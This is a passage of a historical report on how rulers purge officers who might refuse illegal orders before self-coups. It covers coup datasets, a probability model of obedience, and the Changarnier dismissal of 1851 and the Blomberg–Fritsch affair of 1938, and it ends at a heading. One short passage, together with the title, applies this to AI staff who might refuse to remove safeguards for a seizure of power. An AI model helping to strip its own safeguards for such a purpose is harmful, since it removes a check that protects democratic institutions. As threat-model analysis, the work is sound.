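# Purges of Officers and Officials Before Self-Coups, and Whether a Purge of Objecting AI Staff Would Be Seen Coming

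## Why a ruler who plans a self-coup first removes those who might refuse

A self-coup, or *autogolpe* in Spanish, is an illegal seizure of further power by a leader who already holds office. The usual targets are the legislature, the courts or an election. For example, a president might send troops to close parliament, or press officials to set aside an election he has lost. Nobody has a legal duty to carry out such orders, so the leader depends on the willingness of soldiers, police and civil servants. Some leaders have therefore first removed the people most likely to refuse. Changes of military command preceded or accompanied bids for power in France in 1851, Germany in 1938, Peru in 1992 and South Korea in 2024.

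A purge here means removing, forcibly retiring or sidelining officers or officials for reasons other than ordinary rotation or performance. A potential refuser is someone who might refuse to carry out an illegal order that depends on their cooperation. Rank is a poor guide to whose cooperation is needed. The colonel of the only regiment within an hour of parliament may matter more than a chief of staff who commands no troops, and an election official who can certify a result may matter more than either.

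### Self-coups, ordinary coups and gradual erosion

In an ordinary coup, soldiers or other members of the state elite try to unseat the chief executive, while in a self-coup the chief executive is the one who attacks. Researchers who count coups have usually kept the two separate. Powell and Thyne (2011), whose definition of a coup is a standard one, excluded an event because the chief executive had remained in office. Powell counts a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a test that means little for a president who already held power. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook* (2018) lists "auto-coups" among events that do not count as coups. Coup rates taken from these lists therefore leave out most of the cases relevant to this report.

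A self-coup differs from the slow and mostly legal weakening of checks on a leader, which the political scientist Nancy Bermeo calls executive aggrandizement. A president may persuade a loyal majority to pass laws that widen his authority, rule by decree where the constitution allows it, or call a referendum on a new constitution. Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze (2022), in *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt*, accept that such methods can have the same result as a self-coup, but distinguish the two by procedure. They define a self-coup as an organized, illegal action, backed by coercion or the threat of it, that a chief executive starts against another branch of government to keep or enlarge his own power.

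The political scientists John Chin and Joe Wright make much the same distinction in a December 2024 article that Asia Times republished. They give the example of Bolivia in 2017, where President Evo Morales extended term limits with the courts' approval. They consider this a possible harm to democracy but not a coup, because the procedure was constitutional.

A purge is hard to place in this scheme because heads of government can often lawfully dismiss a general or retire an official. Preparation for a self-coup may therefore look like routine administration until the illegal act follows. A purge differs from a reshuffle in its motive, and outsiders rarely have direct evidence of that.

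### How many there have been

Chin and Wright record 46 self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945, including South Korea's in December 2024. More than four in five succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coups. In over half of the attempts, leaders targeted the judiciary or the legislature, and in around 40% they tried to undermine an election or keep its winner from taking office. Leaders declared an emergency in only a quarter of the attempts and suspended or annulled the constitution in about a fifth. A third of the attempts took place in the most recent decade.

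The political scientist Arthur Goldsmith searched more broadly, covering dictatorships as well as democracies. In *Power Grabs from the Top* (2024), he drew on eight existing datasets and his own research to verify 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022. He required that the move be sudden and illegal and that the incumbent take a direct part in it. Another 90 candidates, 38 percent of the incidents he listed, did not fully meet his criteria. He reports that scholars disagree even about where and when self-coups have happened.

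Coverage of dictatorships explains part of the gap between 46 and 147, but definitions seem to matter at least as much, because two other counts that cover all kinds of regime are far below Goldsmith's. Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, counts only leaders who stayed, or tried to stay, in office past the constitutional end of their tenure. On a strict reading, that excludes a president who takes over the powers of congress but leaves on schedule. Pion-Berlin and colleagues started from a general list of 943 coups and recoded it by their own definition.

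| Count | Period | Leaders covered | What qualifies | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chin and Wright | 1945–2024 | Democratically elected | Illegal action against others in the regime, to stay longer or gain power | 46 |
| Goldsmith | 1950–2022 | All | Sudden, illegal move by the sitting leader to keep or extend power | 147 |
| Zhu | 1945–2023 | All | Extension of a term by means outside the constitution | 83 |
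| Pion-Berlin and colleagues | 1951–2021 | All | Coercive interference with another branch, or its closure | 31 |

The success rates also differ. Zhu classes 64 of the 83 attempts as successful, or 77%, close to Chin and Wright's figure. Pion-Berlin and colleagues found that 18 of 21 self-coups under dictatorships succeeded, but only two of seven in presidential democracies. Adding the two under parliamentary government, both successful, gives four of nine for democracies, about half of Chin and Wright's rate. Nine cases are very few, and the narrower definition used by Pion-Berlin and colleagues probably lowers the rate, because closing a working congress by force is harder than manipulating an election, and Chin and Wright count both.

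As of December 2026, neither Chin and Wright, who described their self-coup data as forthcoming in 2024, nor Goldsmith appears to have published a newer release. The general list that Pion-Berlin and colleagues used, the *Cline Center Coup d'État Project Dataset* (Peyton, Bajjalieh and colleagues, 2026), has grown. Version 2.2.2 came out in February 2026, shortly after the project added 47 events from Colpus, the coup dataset that Chin and Wright built with David Carter. The list now has 1,161 events since 1945, including 281 conspiracies, but it covers coups of every type, so its total does not update either self-coup count.

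The success rate of four in five counts only the self-coups that leaders attempted. A president who expects his generals to refuse will often not try, and the data don't include those cases. Some attempts may also have succeeded partly because the leader had already removed officers he doubted, but these figures can't show how many.

### The people a leader cannot do without

The political scientist Gretchen Helmke argues that self-coups become more likely when the stakes are high and the president sees no prospect of a deal with congress, typically because his party is in the minority. In her account, he also weighs the risk that courts will strike down his actions or that legislators will impeach him. Pion-Berlin and colleagues object that she leaves out the army. If troops stand behind the president, he can ignore an impeachment vote or a court ruling. Legislators and judges will not voluntarily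 obey an order that closes their institutions, and the president may have no means of his own to force them, so he needs co-conspirators. Party leaders, friendly judges and civilian supporters can all help, but Pion-Berlin and colleagues rank the armed forces as the most valuable.

Their cases from democracies mostly bear this out. The presidents who closed legislatures in Pakistan, Uruguay and Peru had the military with them. Presidents in Indonesia, Gambia and Ecuador declared states of emergency to justify closing legislatures or courts, but the armed forces would not back them, and all three lost office. El Salvador is the exception, because its president had military support and still failed. In 2020 Nayib Bukele entered the Legislative Assembly with about 50 heavily armed soldiers and police to demand approval of a loan, then withdrew his threat when the Supreme Court ruled against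 him a few days later.

Chin and Wright similarly conclude from their larger set of 46 attempts that most failed self-coups fail when military and party elites defect. More than four in five of those attempts succeeded, so this conclusion rests on nine failures at most. Defection can also be partly a result of a self-coup going badly, since Chin and Wright observe that soldiers can grow nervous and defect when masses of people take to the streets. In Ecuador in 2005, President Lucio Gutiérrez tried to retire the entire high court, and a few weeks later congress voted to depose him. The military withdrew its support and escorted him from the palace only after he refused to go. Purging the officer corps beforehand might have changed the military's response, but it would not have changed the vote in congress.

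People who might refuse to support a self-coup sometimes make themselves known well in advance. Chin and Wright class Donald Trump's effort to overturn the 2020 election as an attempted self-coup, as do Pion-Berlin and colleagues, though scholars have debated what to call it, a question taken up in *A Coup at the Capitol?* by Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues. In June 2020 General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, walked with Trump across a square near the White House just after the authorities had cleared it of protesters by force. Milley then apologized publicly without clearing it with the White House, and in November he said in a speech that American soldiers swear no oath to a king or a dictator. Pion-Berlin and colleagues write that Trump judged officers by their loyalty and readily dismissed them or threatened to, yet Milley was still in his post on 6 January 2021. Six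 days later he and the other chiefs signed a memorandum affirming that Joe Biden would take office.

Research on purges has mostly looked at periods other than the run-up to a self-coup. For example, *Brothers in Arms No Longer* (Goldring and Matthews, 2023) examines which members of the elite a dictator removes after a coup has brought him to power. Such removals are often a form of coup-proofing, the measures a ruler takes to make his own forces less likely to overthrow him. The study behind *Replication Data for: Coup risk, coup-proofing and leader survival* (2023) found that leaders do less coup-proofing as the risk of a coup rises.

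A ruler may dismiss an officer as coup-proofing, because the officer might act against him, or in preparation for a self-coup, because the officer might refuse to take part. A general who strictly follows the constitution poses little threat to a president until the president decides to break it. The removal of an officer with no political ambitions and no record of plotting is therefore harder to explain as coup-proofing.

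### A worked example with six commanders

Suppose a president's order to close parliament needs six commanders, any one of whom can stop it by refusing, and each obeys with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that all six obey is 0.8⁶, or about 26%, so the order would probably fail even though each commander would probably obey.

If he replaces three of them with loyalists who each obey with probability 0.98, the chance that all six obey rises to 0.8³ × 0.98³, or 48%. If he replaces all six, it rises to 0.98⁶, or 89%. Every replacement multiplies the chance by the same factor, 0.98 divided by 0.8, so each adds more percentage points than the one before. The first adds about 6 points and the last about 16. On these assumptions, a president's reason to continue a purge grows with each replacement.

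A ruler who knows which officer is likely to refuse can remove only that one. Suppose he needs six commanders, five of whom would each obey with probability 0.98 and one with probability 0.1. All six would obey only 9% of the time, but replacing that one with someone as reliable as the others raises the figure to 89%. A purge this small can pass for an ordinary retirement, while a ruler who doesn't know who would refuse has to remove many officers. A ruler can also plan around refusal without dismissing anyone. If six commanders would each obey with probability 0.8, needing any five of them instead of all six raises the chance of success from 26% to 66%.

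Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions. Officers watch one another because they risk prison if they join a self-coup that fails, and their careers if they resist one that succeeds. Suppose that three times out of four the commanders all expect the president to win, and each obeys with probability 0.95. The rest of the time they all expect him to lose, and each obeys with probability 0.35. Each commander still obeys 80% of the time on average, but all six obey 55% of the time, about twice as often as if they decided independently.

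A partial purge also helps less in this version. Replacing three officers with loyalists who obey with probability 0.98 whatever the mood raises the chance only from 55% to 62%, because the three remaining officers still tend to desert together when things look bad. The loyalists would help more if they changed what the others expected, for example by moving first and in plain view. The purge may also change expectations, because some of the remaining officers will conclude that resistance is hopeless, while others will realize what is coming and start talking to one another.

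A future seizure of power may also need the cooperation of people who build, secure and run AI systems. An engineer might refuse to remove the safeguards that stop a system from helping with the seizure, just as a general might refuse to take part. Would outsiders notice if that engineer were gone?

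## France, 1851: the dismissal of General Changarnier before Louis-Napoleon's coup

In December 1848 French voters elected Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte, a nephew of Napoleon I, president of the Second Republic. The constitution gave him a four-year term and barred him from standing again immediately afterwards. He could not dissolve the National Assembly, and it could remove him only for high treason. The historian Éric Anceau observes in *Le coup d'État du 2 décembre 1851* (2009) that the president and the Assembly had little hold over each other, so a conflict between them could make France ungovernable.

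Monarchists dominated the Assembly from May 1849. They worked together as the party of Order, although the Legitimists among them wanted to restore the elder Bourbon line and the Orleanists wanted the family that had lost the throne in 1848. The republicans were a minority, and those on the far left called themselves the Montagne. General Nicolas Changarnier commanded both the regular troops in Paris and the National Guard, a citizen militia, which together made up nearly all the armed force in the capital apart from the police.

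### Two generals lose their commands

On 10 October 1850, at a military review at Satory, cavalrymen shouted "Vive l'Empereur!" as they rode past the president. Karl Marx (1852) writes in *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* that the infantry marched past in silence, as Changarnier had arranged with his friend General Neumayer, who led them. The war minister then removed Neumayer from his post in Paris and offered him another command. Neumayer refused it and had to resign. His removal, about thirteen months before the coup, was the first that the public could observe. On 2 November Changarnier published an order forbidding soldiers to make political demonstrations under arms.

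Changarnier was an unlikely defender of the constitution. According to Anceau, he and several conservative politicians had proposed three times that the president restore the Empire by force, and the president had refused each time. After Satory, the general offered his help to the Assembly's majority instead and suggested locking the president up at Vincennes. Even a president who planned no coup would have had good reason to dismiss him, so the dismissal fits coup-proofing at least as well as preparation for a self-coup.

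On 3 January 1851, deputies questioned the government about an order printed in a newspaper close to the president. The order, supposedly Changarnier's, told officers to refuse troops to the Assembly if it asked for them. Changarnier denied that the order existed and promised that the Assembly could count on him in a clash. That evening the president told his ministers that he wanted the general dismissed.

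Louis-Napoleon could appoint and dismiss ministers on his own, but all his other acts needed a minister's signature. Five ministers refused to sign Changarnier's dismissal, so he formed a new ministry. Marx writes that he had to search Paris for eight days to find two generals who would countersign it. One of them, Regnaud de Saint-Jean d'Angély, became war minister. The other, Baraguay d'Hilliers, took over the regular troops, and General Perrot received the National Guard.

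Marx dates the new ministry and the dismissal to 12 January, but an editor's note in the journals of the English economist Nassau William Senior dates the ministers' appointment to 9 January. Either way, the coup came almost eleven months later, and five ministers' refusal had delayed the dismissal by little more than a week.

### What the Assembly said in January

Deputies openly debated what the dismissal meant, and foreign newspapers reported the debate. On 17 January the Orleanist leader Adolphe Thiers told the Assembly that soldiers had raised imperial cries, that Neumayer had lost his post because he would have suppressed them, and that Changarnier had lost his for forbidding them. According to The Spectator of 25 January, Thiers said the state now had two powers, the executive and the legislature, and that if the Assembly yielded, only one would remain and "the Empire will be upon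 us". People often shorten the remark to "the Empire is made" (*l'Empire est fait*), which omits the condition that the Assembly yield.

The republicans had heard the same evidence, but they had little reason to rescue a majority whose leaders wanted to abolish the republic themselves. General Eugène Cavaignac, who had governed France before Louis-Napoleon, told the Assembly on 18 January that his party faced two adversaries and that choosing between them was delicate. One was the government, which punished the mere suspicion of republican opinions. The other was the majority, where the Legitimist Pierre-Antoine Berryer had just presented the Count of Chambord, the Bourbon claimant, as the rightful king.

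A committee had drafted a resolution that included an expression of confidence in Changarnier, but the republicans would not support it. So the Assembly instead passed a motion, by 415 votes to 286, that declared no confidence in the ministry and did not mention Changarnier. Marx remarks that the dismissal was the only measure of this government that the republicans approved of.

The ministers resigned, and on 20 January the official gazette, the *Moniteur*, announced that the president had accepted their resignations. He replaced them with officials from outside the Assembly, then brought several of the old ministers back on 11 April. Changarnier did not regain his command. The Assembly had punished the ministers for the president's decision, and Marx points out that even the party of Order could not deny the president's constitutional right to dismiss a general. To act against the president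 himself, deputies would have had to accuse him of treason based on what they thought he meant to do.

Alexis de Tocqueville, a deputy who had helped draft the constitution, discussed that difficulty in Sorrento on 29 January, in a conversation Senior recorded. Tocqueville listed the seditious cries, the promotion of men who had raised them, the dismissal of men who would not join in, and the removal of the commander the Assembly relied on. He called these "strong indications of plans of usurpation". The writer Jean-Jacques Ampère replied that they might show a tendency, but that the president could stay within the law and still make parliamentary government impossible.

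Senior then asked what people in Paris would be predicting in May. Tocqueville answered that they would predict a coup, in one of two versions. In one, the Assembly would raise a guard of 40,000 men and drag the president to Vincennes. In the other, troops would occupy the Assembly's building overnight, placards would announce its dissolution, and the leaders of the majority would be under arrest or in hiding. He would not rule out either. The second is close to what happened ten months later, but an observer in January had no clear reason to think it more likely than the first.

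### When the president decided

The president could still seek a second term legally if the constitution were revised. Revision required three votes a month apart, each passed by three-quarters of those voting, and then the election of a special assembly. Petitions for revision gathered nearly 1.5 million signatures. On 19 July 1851 the Assembly voted 446 to 278 in favor, 97 votes short of three-quarters. Marx argues that by rejecting revision the party of Order would leave Bonaparte no option but force.

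Anceau dates the decision to the weeks after this vote. In early August the president, for the first time, did not reject the idea of a coup, and on 20 August he and his fellow conspirators decided on one at Saint-Cloud. Only about ten men knew, including General Saint-Arnaud, to whom the president had given one of the divisions in Paris; General Magnan, who had just received command of the Army of Paris; and Carlier, the prefect of police. They planned to strike during the Assembly's recess but abandoned that date about two weeks beforehand, partly because Carlier had been indiscreet and partly because deputies scattered across the country could have organized resistance there.

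Tocqueville thought the plan was much older. In a conversation on 23 December 1851, recorded in Tocqueville and Senior's *Correspondence & Conversations*, he dated the conspiracy from 10 November 1848. This was probably a slip, since that date is a month before the presidential election and he went on to say that Louis-Napoleon had been conspiring ever since his election. He believed that Louis-Napoleon had meant to carry out the coup in March 1852 but acted sooner because of the Orléans Prince de Joinville's candidacy for president and a campaign to repeal an unpopular electoral law before the president could use it against the Assembly.

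Marx also describes the coup as something the president had long intended but kept postponing. Part of his evidence is that by the end of April 1851 Persigny, one of the president's closest associates, had tried to win Changarnier over and told him that the proclamation for the coup was already written. Changarnier reported this to the leaders of the party of Order, who did not take the threat seriously.

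Anceau finds no source showing that the president had a coup in mind at the start of 1851, although Persigny and the president's half-brother Morny were urging one on him. Persigny may therefore have been describing his own hopes. But the lack of a source is weaker evidence than it seems, because Louis-Napoleon, unlike the other main conspirators, left no account of the coup. Tocqueville and Marx inferred his intentions from his conduct, and both did so knowing the outcome. If Anceau is right, the president removed Changarnier about seven months before he decided on a coup. Observers would then have learned little about his plans from the dismissal, but it still removed a commander who had promised to oppose him.

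### New men in the commands

After the summer the president filled the remaining posts with men he trusted. Carlier, the head of the Paris police, seemed too hesitant, so in October the president replaced him with Maupas, a prefect from Toulouse. He made Saint-Arnaud war minister in the same reshuffle. By 2 December all four posts that controlled force in the capital had changed hands.

| Post | Start of January 1851 | After Changarnier's dismissal | 2 December 1851 |
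|---|---|---|---|
| Regular troops in Paris | Changarnier | Baraguay d'Hilliers | Magnan |
| National Guard of Paris | Changarnier | Perrot | Lawoestine |
| War ministry | Schramm | Saint-Jean d'Angély | Saint-Arnaud |
| Paris police | Carlier | Carlier | Maupas |

The turnover also reached lower posts. *Paris in December, 1851*, a history by the republican journalist Eugène Ténot first published in 1868, quotes an admirer of the coup named Mayer. He wrote that after Changarnier's recall, younger and more devoted officers had taken the places of their "scrupulous and constitutional elders". Mayer was writing after the coup had succeeded, when supporters could boast of it, so he may have exaggerated how deliberate the process was. But he praised the removal of officers who might refuse, and said that it was no secret.

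### The questors' proposal

The Assembly made one serious attempt to obtain troops of its own. On 6 November 1851 its questors, the deputies responsible for its finances and security, introduced a bill to let the Assembly's president summon soldiers without going through the war minister. The three questors, Le Flô, Baze and Panat, were royalists.

An episode from the previous, constituent assembly suggests why they wanted the right written down. Marx recounts that Armand Marrast, its president, once feared for the assembly's safety and called on a colonel to bring his regiment. The colonel refused on grounds of discipline and referred him to Changarnier, who also refused, saying he did not like intelligent bayonets. Changarnier, whose loss the Assembly mourned in 1851, had thus helped to establish that soldiers did not answer to it.

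The Assembly rejected the bill on 17 November, after Thiers spoke for it and Saint-Arnaud against it. According to an editor's note to a later edition of the *Eighteenth Brumaire*, the Montagne voted with the Bonapartists because it considered the royalists the greater danger. Michel de Bourges, a republican, said that the people were an "invisible sentinel" protecting the Assembly. His colleague Jules Favre told the majority to indict the president if they believed he was conspiring, and said that if they were only pretending to believe it, they were themselves conspiring against the republic.

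The president had made this split more likely. In May 1850 the majority, with his government's support, had taken the vote away from the poorest citizens, about three million men by Marx's figure. In October 1851 the president proposed to give it back. The left voted with him, but the majority defeated the proposal. When the questors' bill came to a vote shortly afterward, republicans had to decide whether to give control of troops to the majority that had just refused to restore universal male suffrage.

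Their suspicion also had some basis. Anceau reports that some deputies on the right were preparing to arrest the president, and that rumors of the Orléans princes' return were circulating. Bonapartists used such plots to justify the coup. Granier de Cassagnac, in *Récit complet et authentique des événements de décembre 1851*, blames the Assembly's systematic hostility and the old parties' conspiracies. But the conspirators had met at Saint-Cloud eleven weeks before the questors introduced their bill, so the bill can't have prompted their plan for a coup.

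Passing the quaestors' proposal, which would have confirmed the Assembly's right to call out troops, might not have saved the Assembly. The conspirators had resolved to strike at once if it passed, and Tocqueville told Senior that by then the army would have disregarded the Assembly's orders. "We saw what was coming as clearly as we now look back to it," he said, but he and his friends had no means of preventing it. He had a motive to call the outcome unavoidable, since he was defending the Assembly's record to a foreign friend three weeks after the coup.

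Marx thought that the army would probably have obeyed the Assembly in January, when Changarnier still commanded it, and cited the president's trouble in finding generals to sign the dismissal. That trouble shows that senior officers were reluctant, but it is weak evidence of what ordinary soldiers would have done. If the Assembly ever had a chance to use force, it was probably in the few days between the president's demand for Changarnier's dismissal and the decree. Leaders of the party of Order instead went to the president's palace on 6 January and tried to talk him out of the dismissal.

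### The last two weeks

Open warnings had by now lost much of their effect. Ténot writes that false rumors of a coup had deceived the public so often that people had stopped believing them. According to Anceau, most observers expected the president to stay quiet until early 1852, since the defeat of the questors' bill had given him what he wanted.

Preparations continued, some of them openly. On 9 November the president had told officers newly arrived in Paris that he had put men he fully trusted in command of them. Saint-Arnaud sent the troops circulars on the duty of passive obedience, and on 26 November Magnan told his twenty generals to be ready. At the end of the month the president appointed Vieyra chief of staff of the National Guard, with the task of keeping the Guard from assembling. Perrot, the Guard's commander, was on bad terms with Vieyra and resigned immediately. Ténot says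 that people noticed this change but misunderstood it.

In the early hours of 2 December, Maupas received the 48 police commissioners of Paris one at a time and ordered them to arrest leading opponents, on the pretext of a plot. One refused, and Maupas had him locked up at once. The police arrested 78 people, most of them in bed, including Thiers and the generals Changarnier, Cavaignac and Lamoricière, who might have led resistance. By about half past six, placards announced that the president had dissolved the Assembly.

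Some 300 deputies met in a nearby town hall that morning, voted to depose the president and gave command of the army to one of them, General Oudinot. Ténot quotes Oudinot's exchange with a young officer from the troops outside, who confirmed that he had orders and was waiting for further instructions from the commander who had given them. Soldiers soon arrested 220 of the deputies.

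## Germany, 1938: the Blomberg–Fritsch affair

In early 1938 Adolf Hitler forced out Germany's war minister, Field Marshal Werner von Blomberg, and the commander-in-chief of its army, Colonel General Werner von Fritsch, and took direct command of the armed forces. This was not the prelude to a self-coup, because Hitler had held dictatorial power since 1933–34 and no legislature, court or election could still check him. The army's leaders still had some influence over when Germany would risk a war, and the affair removed that last institutional restraint. German troops marched into Austria five weeks later.

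The case therefore can't show how often or how soon self-coups follow purges. But it shows how a ruler can publicly remove senior officers while hiding his reasons, and how much of the truth outsiders can work out.

### The conference of 5 November 1937

On 5 November 1937 Hitler met Blomberg, Fritsch, the foreign minister Konstantin von Neurath, and the commanders of the navy and air force, Erich Raeder and Hermann Göring. Hitler's military adjutant, Colonel Friedrich Hossbach, wrote an account of the meeting five days later. According to this account, translated in German History in Documents and Images' *Summary of Hitler’s Meeting with the Heads of the Armed Services*, Hitler said that Germany needed more territory, could get it only by force, and must act by 1943–45 at the latest. He wanted to overthrow Czechoslovakia and Austria first. If civil strife or a war with another power tied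 France down, he would attack the Czechs sooner, perhaps as early as 1938.

Blomberg and Fritsch replied repeatedly that Germany must not have Britain and France as enemies. They argued that France could put superior forces on Germany's western border even while fighting Italy. Blomberg added that Germany's fortifications there were worth little, and that the Czech ones now resembled the Maginot Line, France's border defenses. Neurath doubted that a war between Italy and the western powers was as close as Hitler assumed. Hitler answered that it might come in the summer of 1938, and that he was convinced Britain would stay out of a war with Germany.

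Nobody in Hossbach's account objected to conquest itself. Fritsch said he had ordered a study of how to overcome the Czech fortifications, and he offered to cancel his leave. The men's silence is weak evidence of what they believed, because Hitler would probably not have tolerated a debate about whether the war was right. But Blomberg's later conduct also suggests that he did not object to conquest itself. In early December, a month after arguing against Hitler's ideas, he turned them into a written order. It revised the plan for attacking Czechoslovakia so that the army could strike before it was fully ready, provided that Britain stayed neutral and Italy tied France down.

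Wright and Stafford's *A Blueprint for World War?* traces the initiative for the meeting to the commanders, who were frustrated that a steel shortage was holding back rearmament. The meeting was therefore also not a loyalty test that Hitler had set for them.

### Two scandals

Blomberg, a widower, told Hitler in December 1937 that he wanted to marry Margarethe Gruhn, who was about 35 years younger. Hitler and Göring were the witnesses at the wedding on 12 January 1938. Nine days later a police file on the bride reached Count Helldorf, the head of the Berlin police, who passed it to Göring. Hitler learned what was in it on the evening of 24 January.

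*Die Blomberg-Fritsch-Krise* (Hermann, 2011) reconstructs the next eleven days from the diary of Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister. Gruhn had posed for pornographic photographs in 1931, and the Berlin police had kept her on their register of prostitutes for years. Hitler told people she had been a prostitute, and many accounts repeat this, but Hermann notes that the file does not clearly establish it. The marriage broke the army's rules on whom an officer could marry. Hitler might have kept Blomberg if Blomberg had annulled the marriage at once, but he stayed with his wife and resigned on 26 or 27 January.

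Fritsch was an obvious candidate to succeed Blomberg. The accusation that Fritsch was homosexual came from Otto Schmidt, a blackmailer who gave the police more than a hundred names of supposed homosexuals after his arrest in 1935. Sex between men was a crime under paragraph 175 of the German penal code. In November 1933 Schmidt had watched Achim von Frisch, a retired cavalry captain, with a male prostitute near a Berlin railway station, and later extorted 2,500 Reichsmarks from the captain. Schmidt told the police, probably in 1936, that the man had been General von Fritsch. Hitler heard of the charge that summer and ordered the file destroyed, but Reinhard Heydrich, a senior commander in Heinrich Himmler's SS, kept it in a safe.

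Hitler saw the Fritsch file on the night of 24 January or the following morning. Hossbach warned Fritsch the same day, against Hitler's orders. Fritsch gave his word of honor that the charge was false, but on 26 January Schmidt identified him to his face in the Reich Chancellery. When Hitler asked how the accusation could have arisen, Fritsch mentioned two boys from the Hitler Youth to whom he had given free lunches. This made Hitler more suspicious, and he had the boys added to the charges.

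The Gestapo, the secret police, questioned Fritsch for hours without getting a confession. On 28 January Hitler dismissed Hossbach by telephone for having warned Fritsch. Franz Gürtner, the justice minister, advised that the material could justify an indictment. On 3 February Hitler made Fritsch resign before any trial.

The nature of the charges made it harder for other officers to defend the two men. General Ludwig Beck, the chief of the army's general staff, took Fritsch's side but thought it obvious that Blomberg had to go. Hitler persuaded Raeder, at least at first, that Fritsch was guilty. When someone later asked Raeder to join countermeasures, he reportedly answered that the problem was the army's alone. If Hitler had dismissed the two men for warning him against a war, he would have had to argue against a military judgment that many generals shared.

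### The announcements of 4 February

Late on 4 February Hitler announced the changes together. He abolished the war ministry and turned its armed forces department into the High Command of the Armed Forces (*Oberkommando der Wehrmacht*, or OKW) under General Wilhelm Keitel. General Walther von Brauchitsch took command of the army. Joachim von Ribbentrop replaced Neurath, who became president of a new secret cabinet council that never formally met. Hitler also recalled the ambassadors to Rome, Tokyo and Vienna and made Göring a field marshal.

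In the decree, which an American prosecutor read out at the Nuremberg trial (PHDN transcript, 1946), Hitler stated that command of the armed forces was now "exercised directly by me personally". Hermann considers this a real change, though some historians call it mere propaganda because Hitler had been supreme commander on paper since becoming head of state in 1934. A 1935 law had given the war minister command authority, and on 5 February Hitler told his cabinet that he no longer wanted anybody standing between himself and the armed forces. Keitel had no authority of his own over the army, navy or air force. Hitler had thus removed the office of war minister as well as Blomberg, so no later minister could become an obstacle.

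Sources agree that 16 senior officers were affected but differ over how many of the lesser moves to include. The introduction to *Werner von Fritsch Reflects on the Relationship*, in German History in Documents and Images, lists 16 resignations of senior officers and 44 transfers. A caption in the same collection, *Werner von Blomberg, Hermann Göring, Werner von Fritsch, and Adolf Hitler*, gives 60 dismissed or transferred, which is the sum of those two figures. Hermann cites 16 generals and 51 other officers.

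Hermann counts only eight army generals who retired on 4 February, including Blomberg and Fritsch, so the sixteen probably include officers of other services. A Berlin cable of 13 February, preserved in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, also gives sixty changes in the higher ranks, but it reaches that total only by including the promotions of nine generals and a colonel, so it may match the other sixty by coincidence. The Ashburton Guardian's *The German Army* (November 1938) counted fifteen generals, including Blomberg and Fritsch. A fair summary is that about sixteen senior officers left and some 44 to 51 others changed posts.

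### Did Hitler plan the removals?

The American historian Harold Deutsch set out at length the older view that Hitler got rid of the main obstacles to a policy of unlimited aggression. Many accounts tie the dismissals directly to the November conference, since the three men who objected there had all lost their posts three months later. German History in Documents and Images follows this view and describes the two scandals as pretexts.

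In a 1994 book on the fall of the generals, the journalist and historian Karl-Heinz Janßen and Fritz Tobias, a retired official, argued that a trivial scandal and a police blunder had caused the whole affair. As Diesener summarizes their case in *Buchbesprechungen*, Hitler had no need to get rid of Blomberg and Fritsch, because both were loyal to him and reliable National Socialists. Blomberg's biographer Kirstin Schäfer largely agrees with them.

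Much of the evidence about Blomberg supports Janßen and Tobias. Hitler would hardly have been a witness at Blomberg's wedding if he had meant to use it against him. Goebbels and several of Hitler's aides described Hitler as shattered by the news, though Hossbach thought he was agitated but not especially worried. Hitler also had no successors ready. He asked generals and party officials one after another whom to put in charge of the army, and settled on Brauchitsch only on 3 February. Blomberg had also served Hitler well. He had put Nazi emblems on army uniforms, introduced an oath of obedience to Hitler personally, and applied the regime's ban on Jews to the armed forces.

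The larger reshuffle seems to have been an afterthought. On 31 January Hitler told Goebbels about some of the coming changes, and Goebbels noted that a big reshuffle would cover the affair in fog. By this account, Hitler moved dozens of officers and diplomats partly to distract attention from Blomberg and Fritsch. He later told officers that he had always planned to take command, but at a later date. In a proclamation of December 1941, printed in the New York Times' *The Announcement of the Assumption of the Direct Command by Adolph Hitler* (1941), he said he had taken command in 1938 to prepare for a war that was then threatening. Both statements made an improvised decision look planned. Hermann finds nothing in Goebbels's diary before 1938 to suggest that Hitler intended to lead the armed forces himself, and the British historian Ian Kershaw also thinks that he decided on the spot.

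Fritsch's fall is much harder to explain as an accident, because Hitler had ignored similar accusations against other men. He knew by 1932 that Ernst Röhm, the leader of the Nazi storm troopers, was homosexual, but made him a minister in 1933. In March 1937 he forbade any investigation of rumors about Walther Funk, an official in the propaganda ministry, and soon afterwards made him minister of economics. Hermann suggests that a minister whom any German court could have convicted under paragraph 175 would be especially obedient. If so, Hitler could use such accusations to control officials as well as to remove them.

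Hitler had also protected Fritsch in 1936, when he needed him for rearmament. By early 1938 the second armaments program was nearly complete, and Hitler reopened a charge against Fritsch, though he had once ordered the file destroyed. He later told officers that he would have had to remove Fritsch anyway, because Fritsch had held back rearmament. The official explanation at the time, that Hitler wanted younger commanders, fits poorly because Brauchitsch, who replaced Fritsch, was only fourteen months younger.

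Hermann concludes from this that the charge was a pretext for a dismissal Hitler had long intended, but the diary entries she quotes record no decision to dismiss Fritsch before the scandal broke. They record years of irritation with timid generals and with an army that was becoming "a state within the state". It seems more likely that Hitler already distrusted Fritsch and took an opportunity he had not created.

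Someone below Hitler may have created the case against Fritsch. At Fritsch's trial, a Gestapo inspector named Friedrich Fehling testified under oath that he had visited Frisch, the cavalry captain, on 15 January and checked his bank withdrawals the same day. If Fehling had the date right, the Gestapo knew nine days before the crisis began that Schmidt had named the wrong man, and it let the case go ahead. Janßen and Tobias reply that Fehling confused the date or answered a question carelessly, which Hermann finds unconvincing. Göring and Himmler both had something to gain from Fritsch's fall, because Göring hoped to become war minister and Himmler's SS was building armed units in competition with the army. This evidence does not establish how much Hitler knew.

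It is equally hard to say whether any of the three men would have refused an order. Neurath claimed at Nuremberg that the November conference had shaken him so badly that he asked to resign. But Goebbels wrote at the time that Neurath was "quite broken" by his dismissal, and Neurath went on to serve Hitler for years. Fritsch wrote in a letter of December 1938 that Germany had to fight battles against the Catholic Church and the Jews, though historians long took him for an opponent of the regime. Many considered the letter a forgery until the original turned up in the early 1970s.

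Fritsch did resist on one point, the party's influence over the army. In a note of 1 February 1938, translated in German History in Documents and Images, he accepted that the army must be National Socialist but wrote that he had tried to keep the party's politics out of it. He also complained that the SS spied on senior officers. He would probably have obeyed an order to attack Czechoslovakia, but might well have opposed an attempt to put the army under the party.

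### What outsiders saw

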